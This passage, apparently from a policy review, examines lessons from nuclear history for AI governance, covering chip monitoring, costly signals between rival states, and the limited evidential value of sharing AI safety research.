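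Knowing about the danger may not restrain anyone. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes a model in which safety work can increase the risk by encouraging competitors to use immature systems sooner.

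### The case for continuity

Hatz's paper reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from private companies, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the two aren't closely alike, since finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

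Some of the differences are also smaller than they seem. HMS *Dreadnought* outclassed every existing battleship in 1906, including Britain's own. The United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Soviet spies inside the American bomb project passed on its secrets then, too.

Chip production is unusually easy to watch. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms make the specialised memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Companies also still publish much of their research, which helps rivals see where the technology is heading. But some of that research explains how to spread training across many small sites, which would make a secret project easier.

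Political precedents also apply to AI. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Beijing could make the same objection to an American plan that froze AI development while the United States was ahead.

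The nuclear comparison is weakest on materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which can't be copied the way a trained AI model can. Better bomb designs also haven't reduced the material needed as quickly as better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given AI capability, which falls by two-thirds every year. Inspectors can look for chips for now, but chips will become a poorer guide as training methods improve.

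### What a costly signal would look like

CSET describes four ways to make a signal costly. A state can make a public promise that would be damaging to break, spend money at the start, accept continuing costs such as regular chip accounting, or bear a cost that it recovers later if it behaves as promised.

Patell and Guest argue that the size of a sacrifice alone will not distinguish peaceful states from aggressive ones if the aggressive ones hope to dominate others. Suppose that either kind of state would lose 50 if a worried rival attacked, and that an aggressive state expects to gain 100 later through domination. A peaceful state would give up as much as 50 to prevent the attack, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 150. If the required sacrifice kept growing, the peaceful state would be the first to refuse. Kydd's example of withdrawing an invasion force works differently, because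 an aggressive state would be giving up something it needs for conquest.

A good AI signal therefore has to remove some of the means of domination, or impose a penalty for later aggression that exceeds the gain. A large enough penalty would give the rival less reason to worry, though it would not reveal what the state wanted, since peaceful and aggressive states alike might accept it. Patell and Guest also point out that leaders who are peaceful now might change once nobody could stop them. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival does not know whether decisive AI is possible or who would get it. Modest evidence might then be enough to prevent an attack.

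One way a state could signal its intentions is to put its chips where rivals can inspect them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather nearly all AI chips in declared, monitored sites. This would be a sacrifice for a state planning to race in secret, because it could no longer use most of its chips to do so. The obvious way to fake the signal is to keep a hidden site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, but satellites reliably find only sites over 600 times that size. A state could also declare every chip and keep improving its algorithms in secret. The signal would be most useful if a state gave it soon, while dangerous models still take many chips to train.

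Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive American government could fake restraint by keeping enough chips at home, or it could take the others back by force. It might also care little about losing the chips abroad if it expected AI to make the country enormously richer. Patell and Guest admit that the idea is far outside normal national security policy.

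Sharing safety research would be much easier. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that sharing ways to control AI would also signal cooperative intentions. A state could fake this by handing over old results and keeping the best ones. But even honest sharing is weak evidence of a state's aims because, as they point out, no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence. If 90 of 100 states with limited aims would share, and 80 of 100 expansionist states would too, an observer who was 50% confident that a state's aims were limited should be only 53% confident after seeing it share. Sharing would be better evidence if the research also helped the rival build stronger models, since a state bent on winning would want to keep that research to itself.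 Even if sharing doesn't convince the rival, it is still worth doing because it could prevent an accident whatever the motive.
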